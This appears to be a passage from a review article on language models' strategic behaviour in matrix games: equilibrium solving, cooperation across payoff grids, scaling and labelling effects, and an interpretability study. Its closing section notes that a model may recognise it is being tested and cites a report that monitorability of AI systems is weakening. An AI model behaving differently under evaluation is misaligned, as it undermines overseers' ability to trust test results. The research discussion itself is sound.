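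In nested tasks, the players care most about a second game, but one outcome of the first game removes one of a player's actions in the second. The model must also work out how this changes play in the first game. A player may now accept a worse result there to keep an action available later. GPT-4o and o1-mini each solved 14 of 20 such tasks.

All these models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. More recently, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, had twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, play newly generated betting games with cards. In 27 games with known equilibria, the leading models did as well as equilibrium play would. Those games are much more complex than a 2×2 table, so current leading models can probably solve nearly all the plain TMGBench tasks. The betting games don't test cooperation, because one player's gain is always the other's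 loss.

### Solving a game and choosing in it

A model could get a perfect score on TMGBench whatever its own disposition. The prompt describes players who want to maximise their own payoffs, so even a model that always cooperates should name mutual defection as the equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved almost the same share of games, about 80%. But in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against the same mix of scripted partners, GPT-4o cooperated in 43% of rounds and a Claude 3.5 model in 57%, according to *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

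More direct evidence comes from current models that solve a game and then choose something else. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) used a version of Matching Pennies in which one of the row player's prizes increases. The row player should still choose each action half the time, because mixing equally keeps the opponent from gaining by favouring one action. With the largest prize, all six models that reasoned first chose the action linked to it at least 95% of the time, much as people do.

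Foster then read a random sample of the replies. All the sampled replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and all those from Claude Haiku 5.5 in the column role, calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. This isn't necessarily a mistake in a single round, since both actions earn the same against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. Some replies in the column role broke the tie by choosing the action with higher joint earnings, so the other player's payoff influenced the choice.

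Inability to randomise doesn't fully explain the gap. When Foster told Gemma 4 which probabilities to use and offered it a random number generator, it used the generator every time and followed the probabilities closely. In the game itself, with the two larger prizes, it used the generator in only 7% of decisions.

Telling a model the equilibrium may not change its choice. The prompt in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the larger models still cooperated when asked only for an action. Removing the statement made no difference, but renaming the actions did. The same models played 48 random games with neutral labels. The best model came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games, and the worst in none. The researchers conclude that the models lacked general skill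 at finding equilibria, but play alone can't establish that, because a model may find the equilibrium and still choose a different action.

### Using a solving test with a playing test

If a model can solve a game but doesn't cooperate in it, it probably hasn't misread the game. A test of cooperation across the 78 games should therefore also test whether the model can solve each of them. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, did well on famous games but solved only 34% of unnamed 2×2 games in which one player's gain was the other's loss. A good score on the Prisoner's Dilemma would be weak evidence that such a model understood an obscure asymmetric game.

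The model also needs the same opportunity to reason in both tests. Akata and colleagues required GPT-4 to reply with a single letter, so a score obtained after step-by-step reasoning wouldn't show that it understood the games under those conditions. The answer format can also affect scores. Qwen3-32B, the best model on TMGBench, solved none of the 2×2 games in Nie and colleagues' test, where only 8% of its answers across all game sizes were in the required format. The researchers don't treat that result as a measure of its reasoning.

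Many studies check understanding more simply, by asking models about the rules. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) revised its Prisoner's Dilemma prompt until Llama 2 answered most of these questions correctly. De Melo and colleagues added a game in which cooperation is dominant and best for both players. The newer reasoning models they tested cooperated almost every time, while the older models were less reliable. A model that fails to cooperate in that game has, the result strongly suggests, misread it. But a model that cooperates regardless of the payoffs would pass, so Deadlock is still needed as a control.

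Finding equilibria doesn't show that a model recognizes an opportunity to cooperate. A model can find them by comparing only outcomes in the same row or column, but an outcome that both players prefer to the equilibrium is always diagonally opposite it. A model could therefore correctly name the equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma without recognizing that mutual cooperation would be better for both players, so a test of equilibrium finding should also require models to say whether such an outcome exists.

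A model that answers both questions correctly may still fail to act on its answers. GPT-4, for example, predicted that its partner would alternate between the two options but didn't adapt its own play.

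## Behavioural types across a plane of symmetric games

An agent that understands every game and acts on what it knows may still cooperate in some games and defect in others. A map of its choices across games can show this pattern, which a single cooperation rate hides. Researchers have drawn such maps for people, and later for language models, by varying two of the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

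### The plane and its four regions

A symmetric game in which players cooperate or defect has four payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation to defect) and the cooperator gets S (the "sucker's payoff"). With R and P fixed, each pair of values for T and S defines a different game, so the games form a plane.

In *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016) set R at 10 and P at 5. They used every whole number from 5 to 15 for T and from 0 to 10 for S, giving 121 games. When T is above 10, a selfish player does better by defecting against a cooperator. When S is above 5, a selfish player does better by cooperating with a defector. The lines T = 10 and S = 5 divide the plane into four regions.

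| | T below 10 | T above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **S above 5** | Harmony | Chicken |
| **S below 5** | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |

The Harmony region contains two of the 78 games: Harmony, where S is larger than T, and Concord, where T is larger than S. The grid therefore covers five of the 12 symmetric games and leaves out the other 73 games. Seven of those are symmetric (Deadlock, Compromise, Battle, Hero, Peace, Assurance and Coordination) and would require an S above 10 or a T below 5. The other 66 are asymmetric, and the grid excludes them because both players always have the same four payoffs.

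The grid varies the size of the payoffs, whereas ordinal games record only their order. It includes 25 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, from a mild one (T = 11, S = 4) to a severe one (T = 15, S = 0). Ties occur in 44 of the 121 games, mostly along the edges of the grid and the lines between regions.

### Five types of player

The researchers recruited 541 visitors at a games festival in Barcelona in December 2014. Each played between 13 and 18 rounds on a tablet, with a new opponent and a randomly chosen game each time, and saw the result after every round. The two actions were labelled with colours instead of the words "cooperate" and "defect". Players' points earned them tickets in a lottery for €50 shopping coupons.

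Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues then calculated each person's share of cooperative choices in each of the four regions. They grouped people with similar shares using *k-means clustering*. This method assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Five groups scored best on a standard index that compares the spread within groups with the distance between them.

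The next table gives the rule that the researchers matched to each group and how often someone following it would cooperate in each region. The second-to-last row combines the rules, weighted by group size.

| Type | Share of people | Cooperates if | Harmony | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | S is at least T | 76% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pessimist | 21% | S is above P | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
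| Optimist | 20% | T is below R | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Trustful | 17% | Always | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Undefined | 12% | At random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **All rules combined** | | | 87% | 44% | 43% | 23% |
| **Observed** | | | 80% | 40% | 46% | 29% |

Optimists and Pessimists show why the overall cooperation rate is a poor summary. Each type's rule leads to cooperation in 55 of the 121 games. Both types cooperate in the Harmony region and defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they make opposite choices in the Stag Hunt and in Chicken. A researcher who tested them only on the Prisoner's Dilemma, or only counted how often they cooperated, could not tell them apart.

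The grouping is fairly robust. It still produced five groups after the researchers left out as many as 55% of the participants, and no clear groups remained when they shuffled the data to break any link between one person's choices. But each person made only about 15 choices on average, which leaves three or four for each region. The rules also describe the same choices that formed the groups instead of predicting new ones.

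### Concern for others and expectations

The types' names suggest motives, but some of the rules fit more than one. An Optimist behaves like a selfish player who is sure that the other will cooperate, and a Pessimist like a selfish player who is sure that the other will defect. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues prefer to describe them by their attitude to risk, with Optimists aiming for the highest possible payoff and Pessimists avoiding the lowest. The two explanations predict the same choices everywhere on the grid, but different choices in two of the games missing from it. In Coordination, a Pessimist who wants to avoid the lowest payoff would choose A, because its worst payoff is 2 and B's is 1. A Pessimist who is sure that the other will choose B would also choose B, for a payoff of 3. In Hero, the two explanations differ in a similar way for Optimists.

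An agent with a θ of −1 would follow the Envious rule. It cares only about the difference between the two payoffs, so it cooperates when S is above T, whatever it expects the other player to do. With T = 9 and S = 6, for example, an Envious player defects, which loses it one point whatever the other player does but removes the risk of ending up three points behind.

"Trustful" is a questionable name, since a selfish player who trusts the other still defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Optimists do. Concern for the other player would explain this type's cooperation, because an agent with a θ above 0.5 that expects random play cooperates in all 121 games. A habit of cooperating without looking at the payoffs would also explain it, and the grid contains no Deadlock game to test for such a habit.

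About 47% of participants were therefore in groups whose rules suggest an unusual concern, positive or negative, for the other player's payoff. Another 41% were in groups that differ from each other in expectations or attitude to risk. A scale from selfish to cooperative captures only part of this variation.

None of the five types follows ordinary level-1 play, which would mean cooperating whenever T − S is less than 5. That seems to contradict the experiment on all 78 games, where a risk-averse version of the rule did best. Much of the conflict disappears when payoffs are ranks, because risk-averse level-1 players then act exactly like Pessimists in the five games on the grid. The clustering method could also have missed level-1 players, because they would cooperate in about half of the Stag Hunt and Chicken games, which is hard to distinguish from random choice with three or four decisions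 in each region. Assigning each person a single type may also be too simple, since most people in the 78-game experiment mixed two rules.

### Language models on the same grid

In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave the same 121 games to three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model played each game 20 times, each time as a single round with neutral labels. For each game, the researchers compared the models' cooperation rates with those of the people in Barcelona and with an equilibrium prediction.

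| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | | 0.78 |
| Llama | 40% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 72% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen | 57% | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Llama's behaviour was closer to people's than the equilibrium prediction was. Like people, Llama cooperated most where S was at least as large as T. Mistral cooperated less when T was greater than R, as an Optimist does. Qwen stayed close to the equilibrium.

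Llama's resemblance to people depended on how the researchers collected its answers. When it had to reply with a single letter, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern became clear only when the prompt guided Llama through the payoffs step by step and a Qwen model filtered out replies it classified as illogical. The researchers chose the prompt and filter that produced the most cooperation where S is at least T, because they considered cooperation the only sensible choice there. People also cooperate most in that area, so part of the match may come from this tuning.

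The researchers also told the models that their prize depended only on their own points. Without this instruction, the models often defected to beat the other player, even in Harmony. The instruction removed a competitive tendency similar to that of the most common human type, so the final maps are weak evidence of how the models would play without it.

Llama can match average human behaviour without resembling any individual person, because the average combines people who almost always cooperate in a region with people who almost never do.

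Qwen's match with the equilibrium is also ambiguous, because Qwen may have been following level-1 play, a simple one-step rule, and not working out equilibria. To choose between the Stag Hunt's two equilibria, Cera Palatsi and colleagues simulated a population that starts with half its members cooperating and in which the more successful action spreads. Cooperation takes over if it earns more against an opponent who cooperates half the time, which is the same condition under which a level-1 player cooperates. Level-1 play and the equilibrium also agree throughout the Harmony and Prisoner's Dilemma regions. In Chicken, level-1 play picks whichever action the mixed equilibrium makes more likely.

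The researchers then ran Llama on a larger grid, with S and T both ranging from 0 to 20. Its 441 games include all 12 symmetric games but no asymmetric ones. Llama again cooperated most where S was at least T, but its choices looked random when both were below 5, which is where Assurance and Coordination lie. Cera Palatsi and colleagues present the new results as predictions about people and have registered a plan for testing them. The experiment on the 78 games gives some reason to doubt these predictions, since 85% of its participants chose the action leading to the better equilibrium in Coordination. That experiment used payoffs of 1 to 4, so the comparison is indirect.

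Llama's human-like pattern may not extend far beyond this setting. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested the same versions of Llama and Qwen, alongside three other small models, in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. None matched the human rate of cooperation. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models did so more than 80% of the time.

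### What predicts choices when payoffs vary

The Barcelona grid varies two payoffs and keeps the game symmetric. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, varied all eight. They generated 1,208 games with payoffs from 1 to 50 and tested both player roles, which made 2,416 choice problems. Each of 4,673 Americans played 20 of these problems, once each and without feedback. The set includes asymmetric games but excludes any without a pure-strategy equilibrium, so the nine cyclic games are missing.

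The researchers trained a neural network to predict the share of people choosing each action from the payoffs alone. They scored other models by how much of the gap in accuracy between random guessing and this network each one closed.

| Model of behaviour | Distance covered |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level-1 play with errors and risk aversion | 82% |
| The same, with an error rate that depends on the game | 91% |
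| Level-2 play with risk aversion, where errors and beliefs about others' errors depend on the game | 96% |

In these models, the probability of choosing action A is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−ηd</sup>), where d is the advantage the player expects from A and η measures how reliably the player acts on it. If d is 4, a player with an η of 0.5 chooses A 88% of the time, while one with an η of 0.1 chooses it 60% of the time. Allowing η to change from game to game improved the predictions considerably.

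Zhu and colleagues attribute the changes in η to the games' difficulty. People were more reliable when an equilibrium gave both players their highest payoff, and less reliable when the game required more steps of reasoning or the better action was harder to identify. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less certain in games that scored higher on the researchers' complexity index, though the correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24).

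This complicates any comparison of cooperation rates. A difficult game pushes choices towards an even split, so a selfish person will seem more generous in a hard Prisoner's Dilemma than in an easy one, even if their values are the same in both. The Barcelona experiment's Undefined group may have included people who were confused.

As in the 78-game experiment, concern for others seems to contribute little to average behaviour, since the basic model contains no weight on the other player's payoff. But generous and competitive people could cancel each other out in the average, and the study did not model differences between participants. Concern for others could also have affected behaviour through η, because inequality between the players' payoffs was one of the features that helped to predict η.

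### Whether human cooperativeness is general

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand introduced the idea of a *cooperative phenotype*, a stable willingness to give something up to benefit others that shows in many situations. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* supports this idea with data from more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, whose cooperation was stable across settings and over time. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* gave the same people ten tasks, covering behaviour such as generosity, trust, coordination and punishment. Individuals tended to behave consistently, and the different aspects of cooperativeness were correlated.

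Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, reached a less favourable result with a stricter test. They had 72 students play four games and analysed the 61 whose answers gave clear estimates. Their model assumes that people dislike inequality, whether they are behind or ahead, and its parameter β measures how much a person minds being ahead.

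To estimate β, the researchers asked each person to choose between keeping £20 and an equal split of varying size. Someone who is indifferent between keeping £20 and both people getting £12 has a β of 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. When that person is ahead, this is equivalent to giving the other's payoff a weight of θ = β / (1 − β), or about 0.67.

The researchers then used β to predict behaviour in a public good game, where each £1 contributed returned 70p to each of two players. Contributing £1 therefore cost the giver 30p, so people with a β below 0.3 should have contributed nothing. β predicted the number of people who contributed nothing fairly well, but not which people they were. There were 20 people with a β below 0.3 and 17 people who contributed nothing, but only 7 people were in both groups. The other 10 who contributed nothing were among the 41 people with a higher β.

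Offers in the ultimatum game followed the same pattern. In this game one player proposes how to divide £20, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The model predicts an equal offer from anyone with a β above 0.5, which was 33 people. In total, 29 people offered an equal split, but only 18 of them were among those 33. A model can therefore predict how many people cooperate in each game without correctly predicting which people do.

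The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because their sample sizes differ. With 41 people, a correlation must reach about 0.3 to be statistically significant, whereas a few hundredths is enough with several thousand people. Blanco and colleagues found a correlation of 0.10 between β and contributions among the 41 people with a β above 0.3, which is too small to be significant in that sample but could be real. Single decisions are also unreliable measures. If half the variation in each of two measures is noise, a true correlation of 0.4 appears as 0.2.

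The studies also test different claims. A cooperative phenotype requires only that people who are generous in one situation tend to be somewhat more generous in others. Blanco and colleagues tested the stricter claim that one parameter can predict specific choices in strategically different games. They note that people are fairly consistent across variants of a single game, so consistency may weaken as the strategic problem changes.

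Players' expectations about others may explain much of the rest. People in their experiment refused low offers so often that even a selfish proposer did best by offering half, which made an equal offer weak evidence of generosity. Expectations can also make a player who follows one steady rule look inconsistent, as with the Optimists on the Barcelona plane.

Researchers could ask each person to predict the other player's choices, to find out how much of the disagreement is due to expectations. If the weight a person puts on others were consistent across games only after accounting for those predictions, both sides would be partly right. People would have a general level of concern for others, but their rate of cooperation would not measure it.

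## Same ranks, different numbers or wording

A full sweep uses one version of each game, usually with the ranks as payoffs. The main objection is that two games with the same ranks can produce different behaviour. There are infinitely many Prisoner's Dilemmas, and an agent might cooperate in some and defect in others, in which case 78 games would be too few. Camilo Moore and colleagues found that people's choices carried over well from payoffs of 1 to 4 to payoffs of 0 to 50, but they checked this only in coordination games.

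The seriousness of the objection depends on what causes the difference. Some changes to the payoffs leave a player's reasons for each action unchanged, while others make cooperation more worthwhile without altering the ranks.

### Which changes should matter

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should make no difference. All the gaps between outcomes scale by that number, so each player's best replies, the equilibria and each player's preferences between gambles stay the same. So does the weight (θ) that an agent needs to put on the other player's payoff to cooperate, because it is a ratio of two gaps. Adding the same amount to every payoff should make no difference either, because the gaps don't change.

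Raising the gain from cooperation is different. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) used the base game below and three of its four variations.

| Version of the Prisoner's Dilemma | Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defect alone | Both defect | θ needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base game | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Every payoff plus 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
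| Every payoff times 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Cooperating gives the other player 3 more | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cooperating gives the other player 7 more | 9 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |

The ranks are the same in all five versions, and the second version uses them as the payoffs. In the base game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. In the last two versions, it still lowers the player's own payoff by 1 but raises the other player's by 5 or 9. An agent with a θ of 0.3 would defect in the first three versions and cooperate in the last two.

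Different behaviour at the same ranks isn't always evidence against a stable disposition. A fixed θ may explain why an agent starts cooperating when the gain from cooperation rises, but it can't explain why an agent would cooperate more or less when every payoff is multiplied by ten.

The size of the payoffs also matters in Chicken. Kundu and colleagues gave their players −10 for a crash and between −1 and 1 for the other outcomes. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time, and most of the models they tested swerved about that often. With payoffs of 1 to 4, each driver swerves half the time in the mixed equilibrium.

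The prediction for multiplication depends on the payoffs including everything the player cares about and on the player choosing without error. The first assumption is doubtful for money, since few people value £1,000 exactly a thousand times as much as £1. As for the second, under the choice rule that Zhu and colleagues fitted to people, the better action becomes more likely as its advantage grows, so scaling up the payoffs would move a cooperation rate further from 50%, but never across it.

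### Ten payoff scales in five languages

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction on six language models. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma presented as a police interrogation. Each copy had to keep its own penalties low. Each got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10.

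The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They ran each version in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and labelled the actions Option A and Option B. One line in the prompt told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. The six models played each version ten times with each of the four pairings of these personas, for a total of 12,000 games. The main results cover 10,000 of them. The researchers report Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite separately because its provider had marked it as a preview, so the same version may not be available for later tests.

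The table shows how often each model cooperated at four of the ten scales. The last two columns show the gap between each model's highest and lowest rates, first over all ten scales and then over the four scales from 1 to 10.

| Model | ×0.01 | ×1 | ×10 | ×1,000 | Gap, all scales | Gap, ×1 to ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 45.2% | 43.5% | 40.1% | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 57.6% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 24.3 | 10.4 |
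| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 68.2% | 19.0 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 41.6% | 42.2% | 41.1% | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 80.9% | 87.7% | 86.5% | 63.6 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.1% | 63.5% | 59.8% | 57.7% | 7.2 | 3.7 |

In every model the differences between scales were larger than chance would produce, although some were small. Repeating four of the conditions for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite changed the results by up to 3.8 percentage points, so a gap of 7 or 8 points is only modest evidence of an effect. Grok's gap of 64 points is clear evidence of one. Greater care at higher stakes can't explain why both Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano went from below 50% to above it.

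The models also moved in different directions. Averaging the five main models reduces the gap to 15 points, although the individual gaps average 25.

Sensitivity to scale also varied by language. In English, Grok cooperated 14% of the time at the smallest scale and every time at two of the larger ones. Qwen's cooperation rate in French varied by only 8 percentage points. Language may not be the cause, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but then asked the models to maximise a reward. The researchers kept this inconsistency to match the prompts of an earlier study.

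### A persona that changes direction

At the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, all five main models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini 3.5 cooperated more with the cooperative persona, as expected. Qwen and Grok did the opposite of what the persona suggested at every scale. Over the whole experiment, Qwen cooperated 80% of the time as a selfish player and 7% as a cooperative one.

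Han and colleagues suggest that the Prisoner's Dilemma story is ambiguous for Qwen and Grok, since a suspect can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the interrogator. If the models take cooperation to mean helping the interrogator, a "cooperative" player would confess, which counts as defection.

Claude's overall cooperation rate barely changed between the 0.1 and 0.25 scales, from 37.9% to 37.1%, because two large changes offset each other. Its rate as a cooperative player rose from about 26% to 47%, while its rate as a selfish player fell from about 50% to 27%. Grok's large swing came from increased cooperation under both personas.

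The cause of the scale effects is still unknown. The way the numbers were written doesn't seem to be enough to explain them, although fractions are rarer than whole numbers in descriptions of rewards and models break them into different pieces of text. Adding a third decimal place changed Gemini 3.5's cooperation by about 1 point, while going from the 0.1 scale to the 1 scale in the same format changed it by almost 10. The story and persona, which stay the same at every scale, may have more influence when the numbers look unimportant. It's less likely that the models are copying how people respond to high stakes, since people usually react modestly, and mainly when the stakes are large relative to their income.

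Han and colleagues conclude that a cooperation rate is specific to a combination of model, language, persona and payoff scale, so researchers shouldn't treat it as a fixed trait of the model. Their results support this for the prompt they used. Most of the change came from the fractional scales, so the results are less of a concern for a sweep with payoffs of 1 to 4. But Grok's rate also changed between whole-number scales, falling from 88% at a scale of 10 to 65% at 100, then returning to 87% at 1,000.

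### Numbers and rankings in the similarity study

Kundu and colleagues also multiplied the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but found no qualitative effect. They were studying whether a model cooperates more when it learns that the other agent reasons similarly. In each single-round game, they told the model to maximise its own points and gave it a similarity score between 0% and 100%.

Suppose a selfish agent treats the score *s* as the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, and assumes that it otherwise defects. In the base game, cooperating then earns 2*s* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if *s* is above 0.5. The threshold for θ is the same as for *s*, both in this game and in the versions with a larger gain from cooperation. A selfish agent that believes its partner is 60% similar therefore acts the same as one that gives the partner's payoff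 60% of the weight of its own. The models' written reasoning supports the selfish explanation, because maximising their own points came up regularly and the players' total seldom did.

Standard game theory rejects this reasoning, and not every model acted on it. Without a similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time, as in *CoopEval*. Six of the nine models defected fully at 0% similarity and reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%.

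The researchers then changed the payoffs for five of the models.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| All payoffs multiplied by 3 or 10 | Same pattern as in the base game |
| Larger gain from cooperation | Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 cooperated almost always from scores of 10% to 30% upwards; Claude began cooperating at lower scores; GPT-5.4 mini still defected |
| Rankings of the outcomes, without numbers | Same overall pattern, with much less cooperation at scores where models were switching |

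These results fit the theory well. Multiplying the payoffs leaves the threshold at 50%, while the larger gains lower it to 20% and about 10%.

The rankings-only version matters most for an ordinal sweep. In their reasoning, the models filled in their own numbers, usually the base game's payoffs, which are the ranks minus one. In those cases they treated the steps between ranks as equal, as the calculations of θ for the 78 games do. Leaving the numbers out therefore lets each model choose its own, which makes the results harder to compare than if every model had received payoffs of 1 to 4.

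Wording had a larger effect than scale. The researchers restated similarity as difference, so that "80% similar" became "20% different". Gemma then cooperated only when told that the other agent was 0% different, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

### Why scaling mattered in only one of the studies

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kundu and colleagues only enlarged the payoffs, by factors of 3 and 10. Over a similar range, none of the models in Han and colleagues' experiment changed by more than 10.4 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model in both scaling tests, changed by 2.8 points.

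Kundu and colleagues could easily have missed effects of that size. They collected ten answers per condition, while Han and colleagues collected 4,000 decisions for each model at each scale. With ten answers, the standard error was around 16 percentage points wherever a model's answers were mixed. In many other conditions the models always cooperated or always defected, so a small effect in either direction wouldn't show.

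The models also had different opportunities to reason. Kundu and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning. Han and colleagues report about 80,000 output tokens (short pieces of text) for 40,000 decisions, or two tokens per decision, so their models must have answered almost immediately. A model that answers this quickly may react to how the numbers look instead of working out the gaps between payoffs, which could show that a tenfold increase changes nothing.

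Finally, the prompts differed. Kundu and colleagues' game had no interrogation, no persona and only one round. In the repeated game, all the main models' choices depended more on their own previous action than on their partner's, which could prolong an early difference. Neither study varied these features separately, so it isn't clear which matters most. Rerunning the interrogation game with step-by-step reasoning would be a useful test.

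### Cooperation triggered by a word

The names of the actions can matter more than the payoffs. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* covers the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, the Battle of the Sexes and Matching Pennies. The researchers recorded how four open models played and looked inside the models for what caused their choices.

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. The researchers decoded which action the model favoured after each one. Llama 3 8B favoured defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma through the first 24 of its 32 layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% near the end, but fell to 39% at the last layer. The researchers call the late rise a *cooperative override*, because it displaces the equilibrium action. Two larger models showed a similar rise but ended with a higher probability of cooperation,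 82% for Llama 3 70B and 59% for Qwen2.5 72B.

In their results, Llama 70B had the highest final probability of cooperation, yet it defected almost every time it reasoned step by step. This contradicts their argument that the size of the last correction explains which models play the equilibrium after step-by-step reasoning.

The evidence from direct intervention is stronger, though it comes only from the 8B model. By changing one component of the model's internal state at a single layer, the researchers could set its probability of cooperating anywhere from 0% to 93%. However, when they repeated the search for this component on new prompts, they found a different one that had little effect on the choice.

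The component doesn't seem to represent a general disposition to cooperate. Strengthening it made the model cooperate more in the Prisoner's Dilemma but choose the stag less often in the Stag Hunt. In the other two games it had no consistent effect except at extreme settings.

To find out what triggered the cooperation, the researchers removed parts of the Prisoner's Dilemma prompt one after another. Each of the first five rows below keeps the changes from the row above. The last two rows come from six new dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels.

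| Version | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No statement of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name for the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs doubled, plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| "Circle" and "Square" for "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |
| Random dilemmas, lowest rate | 0% | 7% | 4% | 0% |
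| Random dilemmas, highest rate | 95% | 39% | 11% | 1% |

For the three larger models, only the new labels made a big difference. Changing the payoffs had little or no effect, which agrees with Kundu and colleagues. Llama 8B reacted mainly to the framing. It defected when the prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperated about half the time when the same payoffs appeared in a neutral task, with wide variation between runs. It seems to have recognised the game and given the textbook answer.

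### Six dilemmas with the same ranks

The six random dilemmas come from the study's 48 random games, all of which use the labels Circle and Square. In 6 of the other 42, both players have a dominant action, as in the dilemmas. In 12, only one player does. Another 12 have two equilibria, and the last 12 have only a mixed equilibrium. The researchers used these games to check whether the override, and the behaviour that came with it, extended beyond the famous games.

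Llama 8B's layers were examined in six of the 48 games, and the late rise in cooperation did not appear in any of them, including two dilemmas in which the model mostly cooperated when it always gave its most likely answer. The internal readings depended instead on which label came first. The override is therefore a response to the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", at least in this model.

The same six dilemmas also directly test the objection to an ordinal sweep. In each, both players have a dominant action, but both would prefer the outcome in which neither uses it. This requires each player to rank the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the six games differ in their amounts and layout but not in their ranks.

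Llama 8B cooperated 95% of the time in one of the six versions, 31% in another and at most 2% in the other four. Testing only the first would have given a wrong impression of the rest. However, the amounts may not be responsible for the differences, because the researchers assigned the two labels at random and the model's internal readings followed the order of the labels. Qwen 72B cooperated at most 1% of the time in every version, so testing one would have been enough.

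The number of versions a sweep needs thus seems to depend on the model. Some models cooperate even when the options have neutral labels. The models in Han and colleagues' experiment chose between Option A and Option B, and cooperated between 42% and 75% of the time overall.

### Recognising a famous game

A capable model can recognise a game without being given its name, probably from the pattern of payoffs. In Kundu and colleagues' study, the actions were called A0 and A1, but Kimi K2.6 still wrote in its reasoning that it was facing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

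Recognizing a game can make a model more or less cooperative. Llama 8B defected when given the famous name, while the larger models cooperated when given the famous action words. A model may therefore cooperate often in the named game because of the vocabulary, or rarely because its training data presented defection as the standard answer. If so, neither rate would predict what the model does in an obscure game.

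A story can hide the payoff table, but it adds meanings of its own. The models that Cobben and colleagues tested chose the equilibrium in most Prisoner's Dilemmas once the stories were removed, and the stories in *TMGBench* made some models worse at finding equilibria. In the interrogation game, the story may have changed what the word "cooperative" meant. A researcher who presents the 78 games as stories would need several stories for each game to separate the effect of the ranks from the effect of the plot.

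### Recognising a test

A model may also notice that it is being tested, whether or not it knows the game. Researchers can look for signs of this in its written reasoning, but such checks may become less reliable. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

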